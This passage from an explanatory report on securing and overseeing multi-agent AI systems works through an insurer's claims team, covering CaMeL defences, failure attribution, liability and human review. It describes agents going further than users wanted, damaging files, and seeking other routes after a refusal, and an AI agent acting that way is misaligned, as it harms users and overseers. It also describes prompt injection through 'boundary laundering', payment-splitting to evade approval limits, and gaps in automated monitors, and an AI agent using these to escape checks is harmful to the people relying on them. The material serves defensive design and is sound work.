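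Dantuluri and Sundi measured how much narrow tokens reduce the damage from a hijacked agent. In a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent with its parent's full credentials could reach all of them. With a token for its own task, it could reach 1.5 on average. The size of the reduction depends on how large they made the simulation, so the more useful result is that the hijacked agent's reach stayed limited to its task. The design still relied on secure identities, because an attacker who could impersonate a token's rightful holder could use a stolen token.

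### What the standards cover

Most of the necessary parts already exist, but no standard combines them. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and token formats with eight requirements, including traceable delegation, narrower authority at each handoff, revocation and enforcement outside the model. None met all eight. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, now requires each token to work with only one server, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. The comparison reflects their own reading of the specifications, and they invite others to check it.

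Standards bodies are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST took comments until 2 April 2026. As of June, NIST's NCCoE was still using feedback to decide whether a demonstration was worthwhile, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The OpenID Foundation has groups working on a common way for software to request authorisation decisions and on broadcasting cancellations between organisations.

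For now, South considers existing methods adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation. Access control for chains of agents that cross organisational boundaries remains largely unsolved. The insurer can build the controls it needs because it governs all of its agents, but it could not do so if a repair company's agents joined the chain.

### Separating the plan from the data

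Permissions limit the damage that an injected instruction can do. A system called CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further and prevents the instruction from changing what the agent sets out to do. It uses two models:

- The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the documents. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
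- The quarantined model reads the documents and extracts values from them, but has no tools.

An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and checks a set of policies before each tool call. For the false claim, the program might read the receipt, extract the total, look up the outage and request approval if the two match. The line about an overdue payment can't add a payment step, because the model that writes the steps never receives that line.

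The receipt can still supply a false value, such as a different account number. The policies therefore restrict where values may come from and where they may go. For example, the insurer could require that the account number come from the policy record. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these policies with a sandbox, which confines a program to certain resources. A sandbox that allows email can't stop an agent from sending private data in a plausible email, but a check on the data's origin can.

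*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks on agents. That test involved one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together.

In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, an orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague named Julie. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly treated this instruction as data. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.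 Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects the instruction if any of it comes from a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can use the data by name but can't read it. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

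| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. But most of the improvement in the average comes from two older models, and the two strongest had little room to improve. The experiments also ran without policies on data, so they show only whether an attacker could change the plan.

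Some gaps remain even in multi-CaMeL. If the plan contains a choice, such as "pay if the outage is confirmed, otherwise refer to the officer", untrusted data can still influence which branch the agent takes. The interpreter can also fail to track a value that depends on untrusted data only indirectly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a successor that found further holes in CaMeL, uses an interpreter with a mathematical proof of correctness. CaMeL also checks one tool call at a time, so its policies can't easily express a requirement about a whole run, such as "every approved claim eventually gets paid". Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), addresses this weakness.

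### Do strict permissions make agents less useful?

The obvious objection to all these controls is that they take away an agent's freedom to change course as it works, which is what makes it useful.

The objection is partly right for CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured task success on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for other dates, but the plan kept running.

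Permission checks that leave the plan to the agent can interfere much less with its work. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran a small model through 45 attacked and 45 harmless workflows. DelegateGuard reduced the share of attacked workflows that leaked private data from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all 45 harmless ones. Each check took one or two microseconds. In a smaller test with models of up to 72 billion parameters, agents also completed every harmless task, and leak rates were between 11% and 20%. The conditions were favourable, since each workflow had one legitimate destination and a grant that fitted it exactly. Muruaga reports that checks which also cover combinations of actions lowered task success by 8.6 and 13.9 points in two settings on AgentDojo, and that 99% of the checks added a delay of at most 0.24 milliseconds.

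All of DelegateGuard's remaining leaks in these tests came from one workflow, in which the agent had to post a code review where outsiders could read it. A program that checks only the sender, the type of data and the destination can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret, and Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the same is true of any check that ignores content. In a related test with scripted agents, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks. But the agents then completed only 20% of the harmless tasks, because most of these involved sending the protected information to someone entitled to it.

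Working out the right grants may be the larger burden. When Tran-Truong and colleagues left one necessary operation out of the grants, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 harmless tasks. When they added one outside address for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. An organisation that finds its agents constantly blocked will be tempted to grant them too much access.

Agents can keep some flexibility if they start with narrow permissions and request more when a task turns out to need it. Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the procedure to the risk. An agent can read low-risk material with a narrow token, the service checks medium-risk actions against its own rules, and a person approves payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. People who face too many requests start approving them without reading them, so South recommends that people set general limits, such as a budget, and that software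 ask them only about unusual requests.

How much performance an organisation should give up for protection also depends on its models. A company that uses GPT-5.5 might reasonably hesitate to give up about 14 points of task success to stop attacks that never succeeded in the test. It has less reason to hesitate over a simple permission check, which also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes. CaMeL's separation makes most sense where agents read documents from strangers, can use dangerous tools and follow steps that a developer can list in advance.

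The claims team fits that description. Its steps rarely change, and anyone with a policy can send it a document. The insurer would lose little by fixing the plan in advance, and a claim that doesn't fit the plan can go to the claims officer. For a team that investigates suspected fraud, where each finding determines the next question, the insurer would do better to leave the plan open and give the agents read-only access and no ability to make payments.

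## Tracing failures and assigning responsibility

When the insurer discovers that it has paid a claim it should have refused, it needs to know which agent or step went wrong, so that it can fix the fault, and which person or organisation is responsible for the loss. These may differ, since an agent that caused the loss can't repay the money, and a claims manager may have to answer for a mistake she neither made nor saw. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, argue that cause and accountability need different standards of evidence, but that both depend on a reliable account of what happened.

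### The decisive step

Research on causes mostly looks for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with one agent's mistake replaced by a correct action. The mistake is decisive if:

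Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive one under the definition. In the refund case, the planner read "3/4" as 4 March instead of 3 April. A correct reading would have led to the right refund. A proper review by the critic would also have stopped the payment, but the planner's mistake came first, so it is decisive.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look instead for the first failure that a run never recovers from. In one run that both groups labelled, an orchestrator got past an early failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to one that reads files. It later invented a file path, and the run failed. Zhang and colleagues labelled the early failure, while Barke and colleagues labelled the invented path.

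### Two failures that test the definition

Suppose a customer adds up her list of spoiled food wrongly and claims $290 instead of $250. The assessor and the critic should each check the sum, but neither does. A correct check by either agent would have prevented the overpayment, so both mistakes are decisive, and under the definition the assessor's is chosen because it came first. This is a poor guide to repairs, because if the insurer fixes only the assessor, the critic will still miss the next error that gets past the assessor.

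Suppose that, to speed up payments after a storm, the insurer lets either of two assessors authorise a claim. Both independently authorise the same $400 payment for a loss that the policy excludes. Correcting only one assessor would not stop the payment, because the other's authorisation would still release the money, so neither mistake is decisive even though both agents were wrong.

The result depends on what happens to the later steps after a correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this adjustment also corrects the second assessor's independent mistake, the first assessor becomes decisive only because it acted first. If the second assessor still makes its mistake, no single step is decisive.

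Sardianos and colleagues deal with this by testing agents jointly. Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when investigators replay the run without the agents in the set S. They compare the effect of removing everyone with the sum of the effects of removing each agent a alone:

ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(a)) / v(all)

Either of the two assessors could authorise the payment, so removing one has no effect, removing both prevents the harm, and ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. In the wrong-sum case, payment needs both the assessor and the critic, so removing either one prevents it and ρ = (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1. A value near 1 means the agents caused the harm in combination, while a value of 0 or below means agents could have averted it individually.

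If a backup agent did nothing in the original run but would have made the payment in the first agent's absence, removing the first agent from the replay appears to have no effect. Investigators can show that the first agent was a cause by also keeping the backup inactive during the replay, as it was in the original run.

Another approach, used in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), divides responsibility for a joint outcome with the Shapley value. This formula from game theory averages what each participant adds over every possible order of joining. Applied to these removal effects, it gives each agent exactly half the responsibility in both examples, so an even split doesn't show whether one agent could have prevented the harm alone.

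An agent also isn't necessarily at fault just because removing it would have prevented the failure. Without the executor, the insurer would never have paid the $606 refund, but the executor did its arithmetic correctly. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study with human participants in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements. These calculations can help an investigator find causes, but someone still has to decide what each agent or person should have done.

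### How well software finds the mistake

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, to test automatic attribution. An algorithm generated every system except Magentic-One, a hand-built team that browses the web and works with files. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and decisive step in each run, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

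Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the mistake. The models read the whole log at once, read it step by step until they found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log they judged to contain it. The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for identifying the step where it occurred.

Newer methods organise the evidence before a model makes its choice. Barke and colleagues' AgentRx turns tool specifications, company rules and the run so far into checks. One check compares the number of T-shirt options an agent reports with the number in the tool's response. A model then uses a list of failed checks to help it pick the critical step.

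In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one agent draws a graph of how each piece of work influenced later ones, and another follows the links back from the failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces which steps used earlier results, then compares the possible causes.

| Method | Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
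|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best scores | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Barke and colleagues | Magentic-One | 71.2% | 36.4% |
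| Barke and colleagues | Flash, a team that handles cloud-service incidents | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The scores in Barke and colleagues' rows are based on their own definition of the critical step. Their score on Flash is high largely because its runs are short, with a median of 3 steps compared with 33 for Magentic-One. Even without the extra checks, a model found the right step in 80.2% of the Flash runs.

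Part of the improvement on Who&When may come from numbering steps correctly. With GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 52.7% of runs, while a single reading of the whole log found it in 17.9%. When answers within three steps of the right one also count as correct, the scores are 71.7% and 68.5%. Bakish and colleagues found that grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the evidence in the log, raised Claude Sonnet 4's exact score from 20.6% to 48.4%. For an investigator who will read the surrounding steps anyway, a single reading of the log may be nearly as useful as Deng and colleagues' method.

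Model judgement is also cheap. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, while a single model judgement cost about $0.05, or $0.18 with the extra checks.

### Why the scores can mislead

A method can score well without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a set of failed customer-service runs in which always naming the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had stopped before finishing the task, and by convention the labels place such failures near the end. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. The methods they tested did no better than that rule on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly beat it on other data.

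The 80.3% in the table probably overstates how well software would do on ordinary failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after an error was inserted. This makes the cause much more certain, but it also means that every fault was planted. GLM-5.2, reading each log once, found the exact step in 69.7% of the Pro runs, nearly four times its score on Who&When.

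Natural failures may have more than one reasonable explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 runs disagreed on the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper argues that models look worse than they are because benchmarks accept only one answer.

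Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions annotators received. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no preferred view of the right approach. Barke and colleagues' annotators used shared guidelines and agreed closely on 30 runs (a kappa of 0.89). Shared guidelines make labels more consistent, but they determine in advance which explanation counts. In and colleagues instead rank steps by how many experts marked them, so developers can start with the mistakes everyone recognises.

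Few of these tests would show whether a method can handle a case like that of the two assessors who both authorised the wrong payment. BLAME, a benchmark in *POIROT* (2026), comes closer to testing this because it includes failures with several faults. An answer counts as correct only if it names every faulty agent and no others.

### Replaying a failed run

A replay tests a suspected cause directly by changing a step and rerunning the rest. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) had a model propose three small corrections for each step. They counted a step as causally responsible if any of its corrections turned failure into success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but this rate is approximate because the counts for one of the four test sets don't add up.

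These were single-agent runs, and only the programming tasks were re-run with the correction. For mathematics, web questions and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the correction would work. A successful repair is also limited evidence that the corrected step caused the failure, because a correction to the last step can supply the right answer even when the original mistake happened much earlier.

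*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent repeat a step and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. This tests what the agent might otherwise have done rather than what an ideal agent would do. The paper validates the method on artificial cases with known causes.

Some failures don't have a step that a replay can identify. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs for an action that made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible. An investigator then has to look for the action that no agent took, which a list of completed actions won't show on its own.

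### What a trace has to record

Sardianos and colleagues propose recording activity at five points that an agent can't avoid if it is to do anything:

- Model calls, with the model version, settings and input.
- Tool calls, with the full response.
- Messages between agents, with the sender and recipient.
- Changes to memory, with the source of the new information.
- Delegations, with the task and authority that one agent gives another.

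Each entry also needs a timestamp and references to the earlier entries it relied on. Without those references, an investigator can see that the assessor recommended payment but has to guess which document or message led to the recommendation. Sensitive documents can stay in a separate store, with only a reference to them in the trace.

As with provenance records, software outside the agents' control should write the trace. Sardianos and colleagues number the entries in each channel consecutively, so a jump from 42 to 44 shows that entry 43 is missing. A digital signature alone can show that the surviving entries are unchanged, but not that the record is complete. The trace should also include the agents' explanations, but only as claims to be checked.

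### Identities and owners

A trace needs to identify the individual agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own history. After a storm, the insurer might run ten assessors at once. If two of them started before the instructions changed, and all ten are logged only as "assessor", the log can't show whether a claim was approved under the old instructions or the new ones.

Shared credentials cause the same problem in other systems. If all ten assessors use one login, the outage service records them as one agent, and the insurer can't block a faulty copy without stopping the other nine.

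The insurer should therefore keep a register that links each instance to its role, model, instructions, start and stop times, and a named owner with the authority to shut the instance down. The owner may differ from the person who requested a task. If an agent starts a temporary helper, the register should also record which agent started it and who owns it. An organisation has to maintain the link between each agent and its human principal itself because, according to Sardianos and colleagues, no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to that person.

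### Reading a trace from the claims team

The insurer paid $320 for food that a customer said had spoiled in a power cut. A later review found no power cut at her address on the day of her loss. The trace, shortened here, has seven entries.

| Entry | Agent instance | Action | Relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake-03 | Read the claim form | Customer's form | "Freezer off all day, 9 June"; $320 |
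| 2 | Intake-03 | Created the claim record | Entry 1 | Date of loss: 6 June; $320 |
| 3 | Assessor-11 | Looked up outages | Entry 2 | 14-hour outage on 6 June |
| 4 | Assessor-11 | Made a recommendation | Entries 2 and 3, policy terms | Covered; pay $320 |
| 5 | Critic-02 | Opened the claim record and policy terms | Entries 2 and 4 | Both documents available |
| 6 | Critic-02 | Approved the claim | Entries 4 and 5 | Approval issued |
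| 7 | Payment-01 | Paid the customer | Entry 6 | $320 sent |

The trace is easiest to read backwards. The payment agent had a valid approval for the correct amount. The critic had access to the claim form but issued that approval without opening it. The assessor found a real outage for the date it received. The mistake began at entry 2, where the intake agent wrote 6 June instead of the 9 June given on the form.

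To confirm this, an investigator corrects the date and reruns the later steps. The stored response from the outage service covers only 6 June, so the investigator has to query the service again for 9 June. The new response shows no outage. The assessor now proposes a refusal, which goes to the claims officer, and the payment agent sends nothing. Entry 2 is therefore the decisive step, but the critic's incomplete check also needs fixing.

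Repeating entry 2 helps the insurer decide what to fix. If the intake agent miscopies the date in 20 of 50 attempts, its instructions or document reader probably need work. If it does so only once in 50, the insurer may gain more from making the critic open every form.

Responsibility for the $320 is a separate question. The register lists the claims manager as the owner of Intake-03 and shows that a developer approved its latest instructions two days before the claim. Inside the company, the manager is responsible for the payment and the developer has to examine the change. If an outside firm built the team, the insurer's contract with that firm may determine who bears the loss.

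### Dividing responsibility between organisations

A sensible way to start dividing the work is to make each party responsible for what it controls, though a country's laws may divide liability differently.

| Party | What it controls | Example of a failure it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model updates and information about known limits | An unannounced update makes the model misread dates |
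| System builder | Roles, instructions, handoffs and logs | The workflow lets the critic approve a claim without opening the form |
| Deploying organisation | The task, permissions, testing and staff | The insurer lets the team make payments without testing it on old claims |
| User | The request and the information in it | A customer knowingly submits a false receipt |

One failure can involve several rows. A model may misread the date, the builder's workflow may let the critic skip the form, and the insurer may have chosen to pay claims under $500 without human approval. An opinion article in Social Europe argues that the law works well when one actor's action causes one harm, but is poorly equipped for causes spread over many interactions. Harm caused by people can also have many contributing causes, though, and a court may hold more than one party liable. Agents make responsibility harder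 to trace because they take many more steps and the evidence may exist only in private logs.

Failures are harder to trace when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose a repair company's agent reports that a customer's working freezer is beyond repair, and the insurer's agent pays for a new one. The insurer's trace shows what the repair company's agent wrote but not why. The repair company may refuse to reveal its instructions or logs because they are commercially sensitive. Sardianos and colleagues point out that no party then holds the whole record. If both companies number and log the messages they exchange, each can at least check the other's account of the exchange.

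Shared rules would help, but the companies' incentives may still conflict. Reid and colleagues say that in open environments, some risks are not the responsibility of any existing actor. The Australian government funded their report, which makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to any.

### Reporting incidents with several causes

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents that involve high-risk AI systems. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argue that the European Commission's draft guidelines on this duty assume that one system causes an incident through one occurrence, and so miss harm that builds up over many interactions.

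One of their examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. Another is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided their work into tasks that each looked harmless. A report on any one of those tasks might not have revealed a serious incident.

The criticism is right about a gap in how incidents are described, but that gap wouldn't necessarily let companies avoid reporting every incident with several causes. Sardianos and colleagues describe the EU rules as requiring a causal link that is established or reasonably likely, and a company could meet that test without showing that its system was the only cause. Reporting is harder when each company sees only a minor irregularity and none has enough information to recognise the overall harm.

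Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to cover cumulative harm and interactions between systems, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. Outside reports would help most where no single company has all the relevant information. The three also submitted their proposals to the Commission's consultation. Their article is about the draft, so it can't show what the final guidelines require.

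Their expected start date of August 2026 is also no longer reliable. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies using Article 73 dates published before the amendment should check them against the amended Act.

### Fixing responsibility in advance

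The main reason to assign responsibility before an incident is that the injured person may never be able to establish the cause. If the insurer's agents wrongly send a customer's medical details to a repair company, she can't inspect either company's logs. The insurer could blame the builder, the builder could blame the model, and the model's developer could blame the instructions. Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU withdrew a proposal that would have helped claimants by having courts presume causation unless the defendant could rebut it.

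Assigning responsibility early also affects what evidence will exist. In Sardianos and colleagues' design, the deploying organisation signs and publishes a statement before launch that lists what it will record and which channels it can't observe. An investigator can later tell whether missing evidence was never collected or has disappeared. An organisation that knows it will have to answer for a failure also has a reason to test the system and limit its permissions.

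A fixed rule about who pays may burden a party that couldn't have prevented the harm. The insurer can't inspect a model's training, and a small business may have no power to negotiate access to its supplier's logs. If the deploying organisation always pays, the model's developer also has less reason to fix a defect. Insurance won't necessarily spread the cost, since Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that some large insurers are seeking to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks.

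The insurer can partly answer this objection by compensating the customer first, since it chose to use the agents and she had no say in how they worked. It can then recover money from the builder or developer if the trace shows that their part failed. Contracts can require suppliers to preserve logs, announce model updates and help with investigations.

This works less well if the supplier is bankrupt or the evidence is inconclusive, because the insurer then bears a loss it may not have been able to prevent. If the failure involves an unknown agent on the open internet, the insurer may have no contract to enforce. The case for fixing responsibility in advance is therefore strongest for duties that a party can always carry out, such as keeping records, naming an owner and responding to the injured person, and weaker for deciding who finally bears the cost.

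## Human oversight and testing of the whole system

After a severe storm, the insurer runs ten copies of each of its four agents. If each of the 40 agents takes 30 actions an hour, the team takes 1,200. The claims officer needs about a minute to judge an action properly, so she can judge 60 an hour, or 5% of the total.

The insurer could require the officer's approval before every action, but she would have three seconds for each. The log would then show a human decision on all 1,200 actions, although she had examined very few of them, and managers and customers might rely on a check that wasn't taking place. The insurer would need 20 officers to judge every action properly.

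Checking a random 5% doesn't protect many individual customers either. If the officer notices 70% of the mistakes she looks at, she catches 3.5% of all mistakes. A random sample is more useful for estimating how often the team makes mistakes.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the management term "span of control" for the number of agents one person can reliably oversee. That number depends on the task, so the insurer has to measure it for its own claims.

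### Sorting actions by risk

Most of the 1,200 actions don't need a person's approval. Suppose 960 only read information, 200 make changes that are easy to reverse, and 40 are costly or hard to undo, such as large payments. If software lets the first two groups through, the officer can judge all 40 risky actions and still check 20 of the other 1,160 at random.

Now suppose the software has wrongly labelled another ten risky actions as routine, so they go ahead without review. The officer's sample has about a 16% chance of including at least one of them. If the same mistake recurs every hour, she has about a 75% chance of seeing an example within eight hours, but by then 80 risky actions will have gone through.

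Sorting can also send too much to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that replaces most approval requests in the company's coding agent. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. A model judges most other actions with a quick filter, then gives any flagged action a slower review. On 10,000 real actions, the quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. At the insurer's volume, the filter alone would produce about 100 false alarms an hour, and the two stages together about five.

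The slower review also let through more of the dangerous actions. The quick filter missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, while the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

An attacker can also evade a limit on each payment by splitting a large payment into small ones. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always succeeded when there was no limit on the total, and never succeeded when there was one. The insurer's $500 threshold should therefore apply to the total for each claim. If it applied to each payment separately, three payments of $450 on one claim would never reach the officer.

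### Why reviewers approve mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result instead of checking it independently. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied something close to it in 36 people, who each had six tasks writing Python functions with a coding agent. The instructions explained that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed these checks but broke a requirement.

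Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed, so low confidence was rarely a sign of a miss. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although part of the difference may be the time the repair took. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference.

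A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Immediately after a task where the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When a correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop would matter a great deal for an approval queue, where most mistakes arrive after a run of correct work.

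Approval fatigue means that people review permission requests less carefully as they receive more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

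Anthropic's software blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that a person refused, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937. But the company used these results to justify making automatic approval the default in its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a claims officer would examine a $5,000 payment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

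Real users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little because most requests are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. People may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, or they may have stronger preferences about plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several designs, including one in which the user approves a plan instead of every step. This reduces the number of requests, but the reviewer has to decide before the agents have seen all the data.

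Some approval requests don't give users enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both problems). For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

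*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the software's warning above the agent's description, because a model can give a calm reason for a dangerous command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. The claims officer should see the amount, the outage record and the customer's own words, taken directly from the insurer's systems.

### One person and several agents

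According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight of AI is theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks, so evidence from real work is scarce. However, two studies from 2026 looked at people in charge of several agents at once.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly run several coding agents in parallel, most commonly three at a time. Participants overlooked agents that were waiting for an answer and forgot what they had asked others to do. Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the work, summarises each agent's progress and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers tried short tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, but they didn't feel significantly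 more in control or better able to redirect the agents.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a Microsoft Research study of a different interface, had a similar result. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgements weren't meaningfully more accurate. A better dashboard might therefore let the officer process more claims without helping her recognise the wrong ones. If the insurer raised her quota to match, it could end up with less oversight than before.

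*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one scientist guided a team of agents through three X-ray experiments lasting more than 50 hours in total. A lead agent assigned work to specialists that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and wrote reports. Of the specialists' errors identified in the transcripts, the scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% in the three sessions, and the other agents caught many of the rest. These figures exclude errors that nobody noticed and cover only one person at one laboratory.

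The percentages understate the importance of the scientist's contribution. In one case, the lead agent had checked the setting and confirmed that measurements could be as little as 0.01 mm apart. The scientist noticed on a map of the results that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent then corrected the code.

A result is harder to check when several agents contributed to it. In the refund case, the critic's log shows a correct sum, and a reviewer can see the mistake only by comparing that sum with the customer's message, which the planner read. An officer who opened only one agent's log would find nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a short summary of each handoff and a diagram of how information moved between the agents. The organisation can then ask reviewers to reconstruct finished cases from the trace, and it can record how long they take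 and which handoffs they miss.

Reviewers can also lose the skill to judge claims if they only approve what agents propose. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend reserving some decisions for people to make themselves.

### Powers to intervene

An officer who can only accept or reject requests has no control over what agents do between them. She needs four further powers.

| Power | Effect | When the officer would use it |
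|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the next action and keeps the agent's history | The outage records look doubtful and she wants to check them |
| Revoke | Removes a tool or permission | Payments must stop, but the team can keep assessing claims |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier state and reruns the later steps | A claim record contains a wrong date |
| Stop | Ends the agent and its task | An assessor keeps misreading the policy |

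When an agent is refused an action, it often looks for another way to reach the same goal. Anthropic's software lets its coding agent try a safer approach after a refusal, but stops the agent and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Stopping an orchestrator must also stop the agents it started. Suppose an orchestrator handles a restaurant's flood claim with three workers, and each worker has started two helpers. If the officer stops only the orchestrator, the other nine agents may keep running, with permissions but no supervisor. Reid and colleagues call for recursive shutdown, in which the stop signal passes from each agent to those it started. Ordinary software should send the signal, using the insurer's register of which agent started which, because a crashed orchestrator can't pass it on.

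Stopping a task also has to cancel every open approval request, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends. Otherwise the officer might approve a payment an hour after ending the task.

Time limits help when the stop signal doesn't reach every agent. With a limit of 30 minutes, a forgotten helper that takes 30 actions an hour can take at most 15 more. Any agent it starts should inherit the same deadline, or helpers could keep starting new ones after the limit has passed.

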